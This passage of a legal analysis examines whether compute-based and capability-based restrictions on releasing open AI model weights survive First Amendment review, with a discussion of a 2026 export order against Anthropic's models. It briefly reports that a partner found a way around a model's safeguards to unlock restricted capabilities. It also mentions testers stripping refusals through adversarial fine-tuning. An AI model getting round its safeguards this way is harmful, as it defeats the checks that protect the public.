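Courts have sometimes applied only part of *Freedman*. In *FW/PBS v. City of Dallas* (1990), a case about licences for sexually oriented businesses, three justices would have required a short deadline and prompt court review but would not have made the city start the lawsuit. They reasoned partly that an applicant whose whole business depends on the licence has a strong incentive to sue. A company that has spent $100 million on a model has a similar incentive, but a graduate student who wants to post a model for free might give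 up rather than sue.

### What each trigger leaves to the official

If the statute specifies which operations to include, two officials with the same training records should get the same count. An official who dislikes Model A's developer cannot change how much compute its training used. A threshold based on training cost gives officials somewhat more discretion, because they may be able to choose which chip prices to use.

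The power to update a compute threshold can restore official discretion. An agency that may lower the threshold whenever it likes can set it just below the training compute of a particular company's next model. Scheduled revisions that apply to every developer from an announced date would reduce this risk.

A ban on releasing any model that "materially assists a mass-casualty attack" leaves far more to the official's discretion. She must decide how much help is material, how many casualties count as mass, and whom the model must help, since a novice and a trained chemist need different things. She must also decide what to compare the model against, such as a textbook, a search engine or an open model that people already have.

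Because different tests of the same models can give opposite results, one honest official could refuse Model B after reading its written answers, and another could approve it after a laboratory trial. A dishonest official could pick whichever test supported the decision she wanted. The developer would struggle to prove this, just as the newspaper in Lakewood would have struggled to prove why the mayor had turned it down.

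Vagueness is a separate objection, based on the constitutional guarantee of due process. A law must be clear enough that people know what it forbids and officials can't enforce it arbitrarily, and courts apply this requirement more strictly when speech is involved. In *Coates v. City of Cincinnati* (1971), the Supreme Court struck down an ordinance that made it a crime for three or more people to gather on a sidewalk and behave in a way that annoyed passers-by. Since different things annoy different people, nobody could know in advance what was illegal.

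But a law is not vague merely because the government will find it hard to prove a violation. In *United States v. Williams* (2008), the Supreme Court explained that a law is vague when people cannot tell what fact the government has to prove. The Third Circuit gave Defense Distributed much the same answer about its gun files. Whether Model B "materially assists" an attack is vague in this sense unless the statute says more. A statute would avoid this problem if it required proof that novices who use Model B finish a named laboratory task twice as often as novices who use a search engine, even though that would be very hard to establish.

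### Writing a standard that an official can apply

A legislature can remove much of the discretion from a capability trigger by choosing the test in advance. It would publish the method, the cut-off, the group whose scores set the cut-off, and how certain the result must be, but keep the questions private. For Model B, the rule might forbid release if, after testers have removed its refusals, the model beats 80% of trained specialists on a set of faulty laboratory protocols and the whole margin of error lies above that cut-off.

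Such a rule gives up some accuracy, because a model could narrowly pass the protocol test and still be dangerous in a way that the test does not measure but an official with discretion might notice. The agency can replace the test as models improve, but it should announce the new version before the next applications arrive. If it changes the test while Model B's application is pending, Model B's developer is again subject to official discretion, as the newspaper in Lakewood was.

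The law also needs a deadline for the agency's decision and a rule for what happens if the agency misses it. If the agency's silence counts as a refusal, the official can still block a model by doing nothing, but if it counts as approval, she has to act to block the model.

The Supreme Court gave some idea of how short the delay must be in *United States v. Thirty-Seven Photographs* (1971), where customs officers had seized pictures from a traveller as obscene. The Court upheld the customs law by reading into it a 14-day deadline for the government to go to court and a 60-day deadline for the trial court to decide. A court might allow more time for a complicated model, but the 74-day total is a useful benchmark.

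They would be enough for written tests and probably for some adversarial fine-tuning, but not for a laboratory trial as slow as the one by Hong and colleagues. An agency could require the developer to finish such a trial before applying, so that the official deadline starts later, but a judge may well count that wait as part of the restraint.

### The June 2026 order against Anthropic

On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department issued an order requiring a licence before any foreign person could use Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5. The order led Anthropic to switch off both models, its two most capable, for everyone. Fable 5 was the public version, and Mythos 5 was the same model with certain safeguards lifted. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the order the first known US use of export controls on a particular frontier model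 for national security reasons.

The order concerned hosted access, not the release of weights, so the episode does not test a weight release rule. But it shows how a licence can work when officials impose it by individual letter without publishing criteria.

The government never fully explained its reasons in public. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic that froze its most advanced* (Gold, 2026) reports that the government said a trusted partner had found a way around Fable's safeguards that gave users Mythos-level capabilities. CNN learned that the partner was Amazon. According to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026), Anthropic described the technique as asking the model to read a program's code and fix its flaws, and said it had revealed only minor flaws that were already known.

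Anthropic added that other public models could do the same. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* describes an open letter in which more than a hundred cybersecurity leaders agreed. The article also quotes an unnamed White House official, who told Politico that the controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us." Outsiders could not settle the argument, partly because the government had not published any level of hacking ability that would require a licence.

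The legal basis was an "is informed" letter, which the Bureau of Industry and Security can use to tell one company confidentially that it now needs a licence for a particular export. Harvard Law Review notes that the military-intelligence rule cited in the letter covers users from a defined set of countries, including Russia and China, but the order applied to foreign nationals from every country. The letter also cited a law that allows temporary controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

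Using a hosted model probably does not count as an export. Harvard Law Review points out that BIS has treated cloud computing as a service outside the export rules, and that a Fable user sees only the model's answers. Commerce could respond that a foreign laboratory can use those answers for distillation. The government would have a better argument that sending someone the weights is an export, because the recipient gets the technology itself, but it would still have to address the export exclusion for published software.

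Commerce loosened the order on 26 June, when Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5, as Geo News' *Anthropic confirms US lifts export controls on advanced AI models* (2026) reports. Four days later he dropped the licence requirement for both models. Frenkel and Swanson's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic’s most powerful AI models* reports that Anthropic had agreed to look for and fix security risks, report malicious activity, and work with the government on standards for these and future models. Commerce kept the right to reconsider if Anthropic broke its commitments or circumstances changed.

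These terms are about as open-ended as the ones the mayor of Lakewood could attach to a newspaper rack permit. Lutnick also said publicly that the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, although no law required approval before a model's release. The week before, OpenAI's Sam Altman had complained about "the government picking the customers," according to Hindustan Times' *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models, restoration begins tomorrow*. The White House had asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a few approved partners.

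Some people suspected the order was a punishment. An analysis in Lawfare noted that the government reportedly had no plans to control other models with comparable hacking capabilities, and that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had publicly celebrated the order. The Pentagon had earlier labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk after a dispute over military uses of Anthropic's models. FedScoop's *Trump administration attempts to punish, ban Anthropic were unlawful, judge rules* (2026) reports that on 28 August a federal judge found the government's actions in that separate dispute "illegal and baseless."

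That ruling does not prove that the June order was retaliation, since Commerce may have been sincerely alarmed by what Amazon found. But under *Lakewood*, a speaker challenging a licence does not have to prove a bad motive if the official had no standards to follow. It is uncertain whether a court would apply *Lakewood* to a hosted AI service, because the court would first have to find a close enough connection to expression.

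### Two lawsuits over secret standards

Legion LegalTech, a company in San Jose that makes software for lawyers, sued the government in Washington on 23 June. Its product depended on Fable 5, and some of its developers were Canadians working from Canada, so the order applied to them directly. According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026), Legion's main claims were that the order went beyond the Export Control Reform Act and the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, that it violated the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how federal agencies make decisions, and that the models count as "informational materials," which the emergency powers act does not let the President restrict. Legion asked the court to cancel the order and to suspend it in the meantime.

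The Administrative Procedure Act (APA) may not have helped Legion much, because the Export Control Reform Act exempts actions taken under it from most of the APA, including the part on judicial review. Courts can still hear constitutional claims and claims that an agency exceeded its powers. But if Congress added a weight licence to export law without changing this exemption, it would be harder to show that the scheme has the court review that *Thomas* and *Freedman* require. In the withdrawn *Bernstein* opinion, the court had faulted the encryption licences partly for this reason.

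No judge ruled on any of Legion's arguments. Commerce withdrew the order a week after Legion sued, and Legion then dropped its claims, as *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted* (Sawicki, 2026) reported on 7 July. The eighteen days without the models hurt a customer, but the dispute ended too soon to produce a precedent.

A second lawsuit concerns the government's voluntary testing programme for closed models, which the White House said it had finalised on 1 August. Protect Democracy, an advocacy group, asked for the framework, its legal authority and the names of the participating companies. When it did not get them, it sued two White House offices and the Commerce and Treasury departments under the Freedom of Information Act on 1 September. The group also asked the court for a preliminary injunction, according to *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules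 for AI model release* (Allen, 2026).

The suit seeks documents and does not ask a court to strike down the programme, but the documents may matter in a later challenge. The Center for American Progress argues that the June order turned the programme into licensing that is voluntary in name only, because companies have seen what can happen to one that does not cooperate. If a court agreed, the secrecy of the criteria would itself be a problem, because developers cannot show that an official misapplied a standard they have never seen.

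### Safeguards and the need for speed

Vagle argued in October 2026 that any system for licensing model weights should include First Amendment protections, whether or not weights are speech. This is sensible because a licensing scheme without them could collapse while developers are waiting to publish, if a court later decides that weights are speech. If Congress includes the protections and weights turn out not to be speech, the government will have lost some time and flexibility, but developers will still have some protection against an official with a grudge.

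Mark and Scher propose four safeguards for a licensing scheme: clear standards for approval and refusal, prompt decisions, access to judicial review, and a burden on the government to justify each refusal. They also want Congress to pass a new statute, because they doubt that agencies can build such a scheme from their existing powers. They suggest starting with OpenAI and Anthropic's existing safety policies when setting the standards. Developers are familiar with those policies, but a company can rewrite its own, so a statute would have to copy the relevant cut-offs instead of referring to the current version of the policy.

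A security official could object that a published test, a hearing and an appeal would take too long. Suppose her staff discover on a Friday that a model due for release on Monday can break into hospital networks by itself. If the weights are released before the process ends, the government cannot recover them by winning in court later.

*Freedman* allows for this emergency, since it permits a short restraint before any judge has ruled. Surveillance law is similar in that the attorney general can approve an emergency wiretap of a suspected foreign agent but must apply to a court within seven days. An agency could likewise have the power to stop a release for a week, provided it applied to a court within that time. The bill that Anthropic has circulated is stricter on the government, because Commerce would have to persuade a federal judge before blocking any release.

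Courts can also move quickly. In 1979 the magazine *The Progressive* planned to print an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. A federal judge in Wisconsin issued a temporary order against it on 9 March and a longer one on 26 March, after seeing some of the government's evidence in private. A licence dispute over Model B could follow a similar timetable. The government dropped its case against the magazine after another newspaper printed much the same information, so no higher court reviewed the judge's order. A licence for weights could likewise lose its purpose if a foreign developer published a comparable model.

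The burden of proof is harder for the security official to accept than the timetable. If the evidence about Model B is evenly balanced when the 60 days run out, the government loses and the developer may publish. Wrongly allowing a film does limited harm, but wrongly allowing the release of a model that can help a novice grow a pathogen could do catastrophic and permanent harm. Congress could let the restraint continue for a few weeks during a fast appeal, but it could not safely resolve every doubt in the government's favor, because test results will often be uncertain and restraints would become routine.

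Mark and Scher worry about a different delay, the time it takes to write the standards. Federal agencies normally propose a rule, collect public comments and answer them before the rule takes effect, which can easily take a year or more. By then the test may suit models that nobody uses any longer. An agency that shows good cause can sometimes issue an interim rule and collect comments afterwards, but developers would then have to follow a standard before they had a chance to criticise it.

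## How each trigger, and a combination of them, fares in court

Suppose Congress is considering two bills. The first bans publishing the weights of any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. The second bans publishing the weights of any model that can substantially help a novice make a pathogen. Both bans are permanent, and a court has accepted that weights are at least partly speech.

The compute ban would probably face intermediate scrutiny, as long as Congress justified it by harms such as autonomous hacking. The pathogen ban would probably face strict scrutiny. Under either standard, the court examines tailoring, or how closely the law's reach matches the harm. False alarms such as Model A and misses such as Model B both count against a law, but the weight of each depends on the standard.

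### A compute ban under *O'Brien* and *Ward*

In the spring of 1966, David O'Brien burned his draft registration card on the steps of a South Boston courthouse to protest against the Vietnam War. As the free speech group FIRE's *What can burning a draft card teach us about agentic AI?* recounts, the Supreme Court upheld his conviction because the government was punishing him for destroying the card, not for his message. In *United States v. O'Brien* (1968), the justices asked four questions about such a law:

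1. Does the government have the constitutional power to pass it?
2. Does it further an important interest?
3. Is that interest unrelated to suppressing expression?
4. Does it restrict expression no more than is essential to that interest?

The compute ban should pass the first two easily, and the third depends on the legislative record. The fourth is harder, but the Court made it easier for governments in *Ward*, the case about sound equipment in Central Park. It held that a rule need not be the least restrictive one available, as long as the government would achieve its aim less effectively without the rule. The justices also judged New York's rule by the noise problem as a whole, not by one concert, so Model A's developer cannot win just by proving that Model A is safe.

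But the Court added in *Ward* that a rule fails if a substantial portion of its burden on speech does not advance the government's goals. A year earlier, in *Frisby v. Schultz* (1988), it upheld a ban on picketing outside a particular home but said that a complete ban is narrowly tailored only if each activity it covers is an appropriately targeted evil. Hardly anyone claims that every model trained with more than 10^26 operations is dangerous. Even Heim and Koessler, who defend compute thresholds, would use them only to decide which models to examine.

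The government also has to explain why it did not choose a milder measure. Massachusetts lost *McCullen*, even though its law was content-neutral, because it had not seriously tried measures that would have restricted less speech. For model weights, one milder measure is to test each large model and let the developer publish it if it passes. The government could correctly object that tests miss some dangers, but that is a good reason to improve the tests and only a weak reason to ban untested models.

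A permanent compute ban would therefore probably fail even under the lenient standard. A rule that delays the release of large models for a few weeks of testing has a much better chance of surviving, because Model A's developer can still publish after the delay.

### How much the misses matter

Missing some dangerous models hurts a compute rule less in court than covering harmless ones, judging by the Supreme Court's *Free Speech Coalition, Inc. v. Paxton* (2025). Texas had required commercial websites to check visitors' ages if more than a third of their material was sexual and harmful to minors. Adults have a right to see that material, but six justices held that the age check burdened this right only incidentally, so they applied intermediate scrutiny and upheld the law. The challengers had objected that children would find similar material on websites the law did not cover. Justice Thomas,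 citing the TikTok case, answered that this standard does not require a state to avoid all underinclusiveness.

The government could say the same about Model B. But under *Turner*, it must show that a rule will relieve a real harm in a direct and material way, and a 10^26 threshold that missed almost every dangerous open model would not do that. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp took about one twenty-sixth of that much compute in 2025, and training keeps getting more efficient. A developer that sued three years after the law passed could therefore bring better evidence that the threshold misses dangerous models than one that sued at once.

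*Paxton* may also help a testing requirement by distinguishing burdens from bans. Thomas distinguished earlier cases in which the Court had applied strict scrutiny to internet and telephone indecency laws, saying those laws were bans and the Texas law was only a burden. The Cato Institute criticises the opinion but also reads it as holding that burdens and bans can face different levels of scrutiny. A pre-release test resembles an age check in that everyone must go through it and most are then allowed to proceed.

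The comparison does not hold for the models that fail. Texas already had the power to keep the material from children, so the age check only enforced a valid limit. The government would first have to establish that it may keep Model B from the public. It could argue that instructions for a pathogen are speech integral to a crime, a category traditionally outside the First Amendment, but *Chiles* makes that argument harder when the developer has no particular criminal in mind.

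### A pathogen ban under strict scrutiny

Thomas's opinion is discouraging for any government that has to pass strict scrutiny. He wrote that the standard does its job only if it is "fatal in fact absent truly extraordinary circumstances." By his count, the Court has only once found that a law triggered strict scrutiny under the First Amendment and satisfied it. That was in *Holder*, on support for terrorist groups, and he called even that an unusual application because the Court deferred to the executive on national security. (He discounted *Williams-Yulee v. Florida Bar*, a 2015 case on judicial candidates asking for donations, because only four justices in that majority thought strict scrutiny applied.)

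The pathogen ban would stop Model B and let Model A through, so any false alarms would come from testing mistakes rather than the design of the law. Preventing a mass-casualty attack is plainly a compelling interest. But the government would still have to prove that publishing Model B creates the danger and that nothing less than a ban would prevent it.

The Court wanted proof of a direct causal link in *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), when it struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors. The state's studies showed only a correlation between the games and aggression. Thomas cited *Brown* in *Paxton* as a case in which the Court declined to defer to a legislature's view of competing studies.

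A developer would cite the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues against the pathogen ban. In that trial, novices with AI were no more likely to finish the core tasks than novices without it. The government would answer that the trial was small and used models from 2025, and that novices did far better with AI on written problems. A judge could easily find this record as ambiguous as California's.

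The government would do better with evidence about Model B itself or a model of similar ability. That evidence should show that novices get further with the model than with a search engine and the open models they already have. The government should run the tests after adversarial fine-tuning.

Nobody can ethically test the final step, in which a novice makes a real pathogen. In *Holder*, the Court accepted that a government trying to prevent imminent harm to national security need not conclusively connect every piece of evidence. A court might therefore accept a chain of indirect evidence, especially if government scientists had produced it before the dispute began.

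The developer would then propose less restrictive alternatives. It could publish a version of Model B without the dangerous biology and offer the full version to vetted laboratories through a hosted service. Congress could also require companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen their orders, which would barely restrict speech. In *Ashcroft v. ACLU* (2004), about an earlier law on sexual material online, the government had to show that filtering software would work less well than the statute. The government would likewise have to show why screening DNA orders is not enough, perhaps because some foreign suppliers would not do it.

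### Models from abroad

A ban on American releases does little good if people can download an equally capable model from China. The Chinese company Z.ai published GLM-5.2 in June 2026, and its compatriot Moonshot AI published Kimi K3 in July. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) cites data from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to different models. In August, 60% of its traffic from American users went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. That figure leaves out people who run the models on their own machines.

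*Ashcroft* shows how this could hurt the government. One witness had estimated that 40% of the material harmful to minors came from overseas, where filters could block it but the statute did not reach. The Court counted this against the law. The same objection would be much weaker under intermediate scrutiny as applied in *Paxton*.

The government's best answer is that Model B may be ahead of anything available from abroad. Britain's AI Security Institute found that the leading open model was about four to seven months behind the best closed ones on hacking tasks. Delaying an American model's release by half a year could be worthwhile if it gave vaccine makers or network defenders time to prepare. But this argument supports only a ban that ends once a comparable model is public. Under such a ban, small improvements from one release to the next could add up to a dangerous model, as Wallace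 and colleagues warned.

Congress could instead forbid American websites to host dangerous foreign weights and forbid Americans to download them. This law would fit the danger better, although a determined attacker could still get the weights from foreign servers. It would also restrict far more people. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law under which the post office held back communist propaganda from abroad until the addressee asked for it in writing. *AI + 1A* (Barthold, 2026) relies on this right to receive information, whatever its source, to argue that the First Amendment protects AI outputs.

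### Accuracy and leniency

For pathogens, a compute threshold is more likely than a capability trigger to get lenient review, though it fits the danger less well. It may qualify for intermediate scrutiny, but it lets Model B through, and a ban based on it would stop too many harmless models. A capability trigger can classify both models correctly, but the court would demand a kind of proof that hardly any government has managed to supply.

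This conflict largely disappears for autonomous hacking, because a trigger that measures an actual break-in is probably content-neutral and also closely tied to the harm. Congress could defend it under *O'Brien* with ordinary evidence. Legislators can therefore get both lenient review and an accurate trigger for some capabilities, and capability triggers may not all meet the same resistance.

### What a compute filter changes

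Most serious proposals combine the two. The law uses compute to choose which models to test, and the test results determine which ones the developer may publish. To compare the combinations, suppose developers want to publish 1,000 open-weight models, 40 of which are dangerous. The compute threshold covers 100 models, including 20 of the dangerous ones. The test detects 80% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones.

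| Rule | Models tested | Dangerous models stopped | Harmless models stopped | Dangerous models missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute ban | 0 | 20 | 80 | 20 |
| Test every model | 1,000 | 32 | 48 | 8 |
| Test models above the threshold | 100 | 16 | 4 | 24 |
| Test models above the threshold, plus 75 smaller ones that look risky | 175 | 28 | 7 | 12 |

The last row assumes that an agency can pick out 75 smaller models, for example because their developers used specialised biology data, and that 15 of these are dangerous. Testing every model stops more harmless models than dangerous ones, because there are so many harmless models to misjudge. Testing only the models above the threshold almost eliminates these errors, but it misses more dangerous models than the outright compute ban does.

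That trade-off is easier to defend under intermediate scrutiny, where courts worry more about needless restrictions than about gaps, than under strict scrutiny. A developer whose large model fails the pathogen test can point to Model B, which the law doesn't require anyone to test, and question how serious the government is about pathogens. The government could cite *Williams-Yulee*, where the Court allowed a state to address the most pressing part of a problem first, and add that testing every model would be too expensive. This reply would be more convincing if the law also required testing for some risky smaller models.

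As with a licence, the compute threshold decides only which models must be tested, so it does not make a refusal content-neutral. Courts would probably apply intermediate scrutiny to the wait for a test and strict scrutiny to a refusal based on what the model can explain about pathogens. If the model failed because it broke into a network by itself, courts would probably apply intermediate scrutiny to both the wait and the refusal.

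### SB 1047 and the governor's objection

California came close to adopting such a law in 2024. The final version of SB 1047 covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train. It would have prohibited developers from making a covered model available if there was an unreasonable risk that the model would cause or materially enable a critical harm, such as mass casualties from a biological weapon. Developers would not have needed official permission first, so the bill was closer to punishment after publication than to a licence.

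An earlier version also covered models as capable as those above the threshold. Developers of these models had to either certify that they had reasonably excluded the possibility of extremely hazardous capabilities or add precautions that would be almost impossible to maintain once the weights were public. Salib, Bloomfield and Rozenshtein defended this version in Lawfare, arguing that it restricted open release only when the developer could not certify the model. They thought a regulator could lawfully block the release of a model that helped its testers design a new bioweapon. They accepted that the law might fail if the regulator rejected every certificate without reading it, or set standards that no developer could meet.

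The tailoring argument depends on the premise that the law need not be the least restrictive one available, which is correct under intermediate scrutiny. If a court applied strict scrutiny to a refusal over pathogen instructions, the bill's defenders would have to show much more.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. His veto message objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public a false sense of security because smaller specialised models might be equally or more dangerous. He also objected that it applied strict standards to even the most basic functions when a large system performed them. Model B illustrates his first objection. It fell far below both thresholds, so its developer could have published it without meeting any of the bill's requirements. Model A would have been covered, but its developer could probably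 have published it after showing that the filtering held.

### A presumption that the developer can rebut

The European Union's AI Act, by contrast, presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations has "systemic risk", meaning roughly that its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Its developer must notify the European Commission, but may argue that the model, exceptionally, does not present such risks. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. Developers of models with systemic risk have extra duties, including testing the models, reducing their risks and reporting incidents.

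An American release rule could borrow this design. Congress might presume that a model trained with more than 10^26 operations is too dangerous to publish, and lift the ban once the developer shows otherwise. Model A's developer could then submit its test results and publish the weights.

The difficulty with a presumption is that it puts the burden of proof on the developer. In *Speiser v. Randall* (1958), California had made veterans who wanted a tax exemption prove that they did not advocate overthrowing the government. The Supreme Court held that the state could not put that burden on speakers, because people who are unsure of persuading an official will keep quiet. The *Freedman* safeguards put the burden on the censor for similar reasons. A presumption is safer if the developer only has to run specified tests and hand over the results, and the government must then prove the danger. That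 version is almost the same as a compute filter followed by a test.

The power to designate smaller models is the more valuable part of the European design, since it could cover models that a compute threshold misses. It might still not cover Model B, because a narrow biology specialist does not match the most advanced general models overall. An American version would have to name the dangerous capability. It would also need published criteria for designating a small model, or officials could use the power against developers they dislike.

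### Bills before Congress

Representative Nathaniel Moran's *AI Incident Reporting Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would give the Commerce Department 180 days to set "capability or other thresholds" for models that could pose significant risks to national security or public safety. The department would have to give particular weight to whether a model has certain listed capabilities. These include providing help with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons to people who would otherwise lack that ability, and materially speeding up cyberattacks on important software or critical infrastructure.

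thezvi, in *The Once And Future Fable #5*, calls the bill's capability-based threshold tricky but great in theory. The words "or other" mean that Commerce could still use compute. The bill also covers anyone who fine-tunes a model until it meets a threshold, which answers a serious weakness of counting only the original training run.

The bill would require developers to report a listed capability or incident within seven days of learning of it, with penalties of up to $2 million a day for violations. It would not restrict publication. Its definition of capabilities would be legally riskier in a release ban, because Commerce could add any other capability related to serious harm, and because the definition puts what models explain and what they do in one list. LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2026) shows that the bill went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee in June and has no amendments on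 file.

The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July, combines company size with a danger standard. A developer falls in the "large" tier if it has more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in specified spending (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026). The "very large" tier requires $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending. According to PolicyRisk, the Commerce Secretary could suspend or limit a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order could lapse after about 45 days. A final order would generally last up to 90 days and could be renewed.

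A temporary order that requires imminent danger is much easier to defend than a permanent ban on large models, although repeated renewals could turn the order into such a ban. The bill's definition of catastrophic risk counts help with weapons only if it is "not otherwise publicly available." This limit improves the bill's tailoring, because a model that adds nothing to what foreign models already offer would presumably fall outside that part of the definition.

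Another bill, from 2025, pairs a 10^26 threshold with mandatory government evaluation. Biometric Update reports that the Energy Secretary could propose a new definition, but it would take effect only if Congress approved it by joint resolution. That requirement would stop an official from adjusting the threshold to catch a particular company, but it would also make the threshold very slow to update.

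### What developers and advocates asked for in 2026

The debate over open weights intensified after Kimi K3 came out. On 22 July, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reported that both companies were warning policymakers about the risks of powerful open-weight models. Two days later, a large group of companies responded in a letter published by Microsoft, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). The companies conceded that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because modified versions are hard to trace and developers cannot take back a release. But they opposed prohibition and "premature restrictions", arguing that defenders need models as capable as those attackers use. They also favoured protections tied to demonstrated harms, which sounds closer to a capability trigger than to a size limit, though the letter does not propose a legal test.

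*Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* (Masnick, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Google signed the letter a few days after it appeared. Anthropic did not sign. In a statement that month, it said that it had never advocated a ban on open-weight models and that those without dangerous capabilities are a public good. It wants mandatory pre-release testing of every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. It also doubts that access to powerful models necessarily helps defenders more than attackers, especially in biology, where a new vaccine takes far longer to deploy than a virus takes to spread.

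This is essentially a filter followed by a test, and Anthropic's circulated draft bill would use compute and money for much of the filtering. In its statement, Anthropic speaks favourably of proposals that entirely exempt start-ups' and universities' less capable models. That keeps testing affordable, but Model B could come from such a start-up. Anthropic also acknowledges that testing would have to be global to be effective, and that China's government would need to take part. A developer challenging a purely American ban could quote that in court. Masnick criticised the statement in a headline accusing Anthropic of wanting to ban everything that makes open models good.

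The Cato Institute's *Open Source AI May Be a Solution, Not a Threat* argues that special limits on open models endanger innovation and liberty more than the models endanger security. In December the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, urged lawmakers to preserve access to open weights (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*).

In *Open Models, Closed Minds*, Stout (2026) argues that the government should regulate access to hosted models and leave the weights alone. He expects restrictions on services and transactions to survive in court more easily than a ban on releasing weights for free. He is probably right about the law, but when someone runs Model B on a private machine, no service provider can see what they ask it.

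Two other proposals avoid a general ban. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes letting AI companies cooperate on security without antitrust liability if they agree to publish capable open-weight models on a schedule, once each model has passed an independent risk evaluation. Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems* describes a November report in which two House committee chairmen propose barring Chinese models from federal systems and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. The trigger is a model's country of origin, so the ban would not affect Model B if an American company had trained it. The government has more freedom to decide what it runs on its own computers than to decide what the public may download.

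### Five designs compared

The table compares five designs for a ban on open-weight release that mainly targets models' help with pathogens. It assumes that a court treats weights as at least partly speech, that the compute threshold is 10^26 operations and that Model A's filtering survives testing. The procedure column applies if developers need a licence before they publish. If the ban instead targeted a capability the model exercises by itself, such as breaking into a network, the third, fourth and fifth designs would probably face only intermediate scrutiny.

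| Design | Likely classification | Likely scrutiny | Procedure needed | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | content-neutral, if the record rests on harms other than what models tell people | intermediate; a permanent ban probably fails, a short testing delay probably passes | clear standards and court review | blocked | free to publish |
| Cost or revenue threshold | neutral in wording but speaker-based | intermediate, with a higher risk of strict, especially for revenue | clear standards and court review | blocked above a $100 million cost threshold at $2 per chip-hour; under a revenue threshold, depends on the company | free to publish under the cost threshold; under a revenue threshold, depends on the company |
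| Capability trigger | content-based | strict | the *Freedman* safeguards | free to publish | blocked, if someone tests it |
| Compute filter plus capability test | neutral for the duty to test, content-based for a refusal | intermediate for the wait, strict for a refusal | the *Freedman* safeguards for a refusal | tested, then free to publish | free to publish and never tested |
| Rebuttable presumption | as for the filter plus test | as for the filter plus test, with extra risk if the developer must prove safety | the *Freedman* safeguards, with the final burden of proof on the government | blocked at first, free to publish after rebuttal | free to publish, unless an agency can designate small models for this capability |
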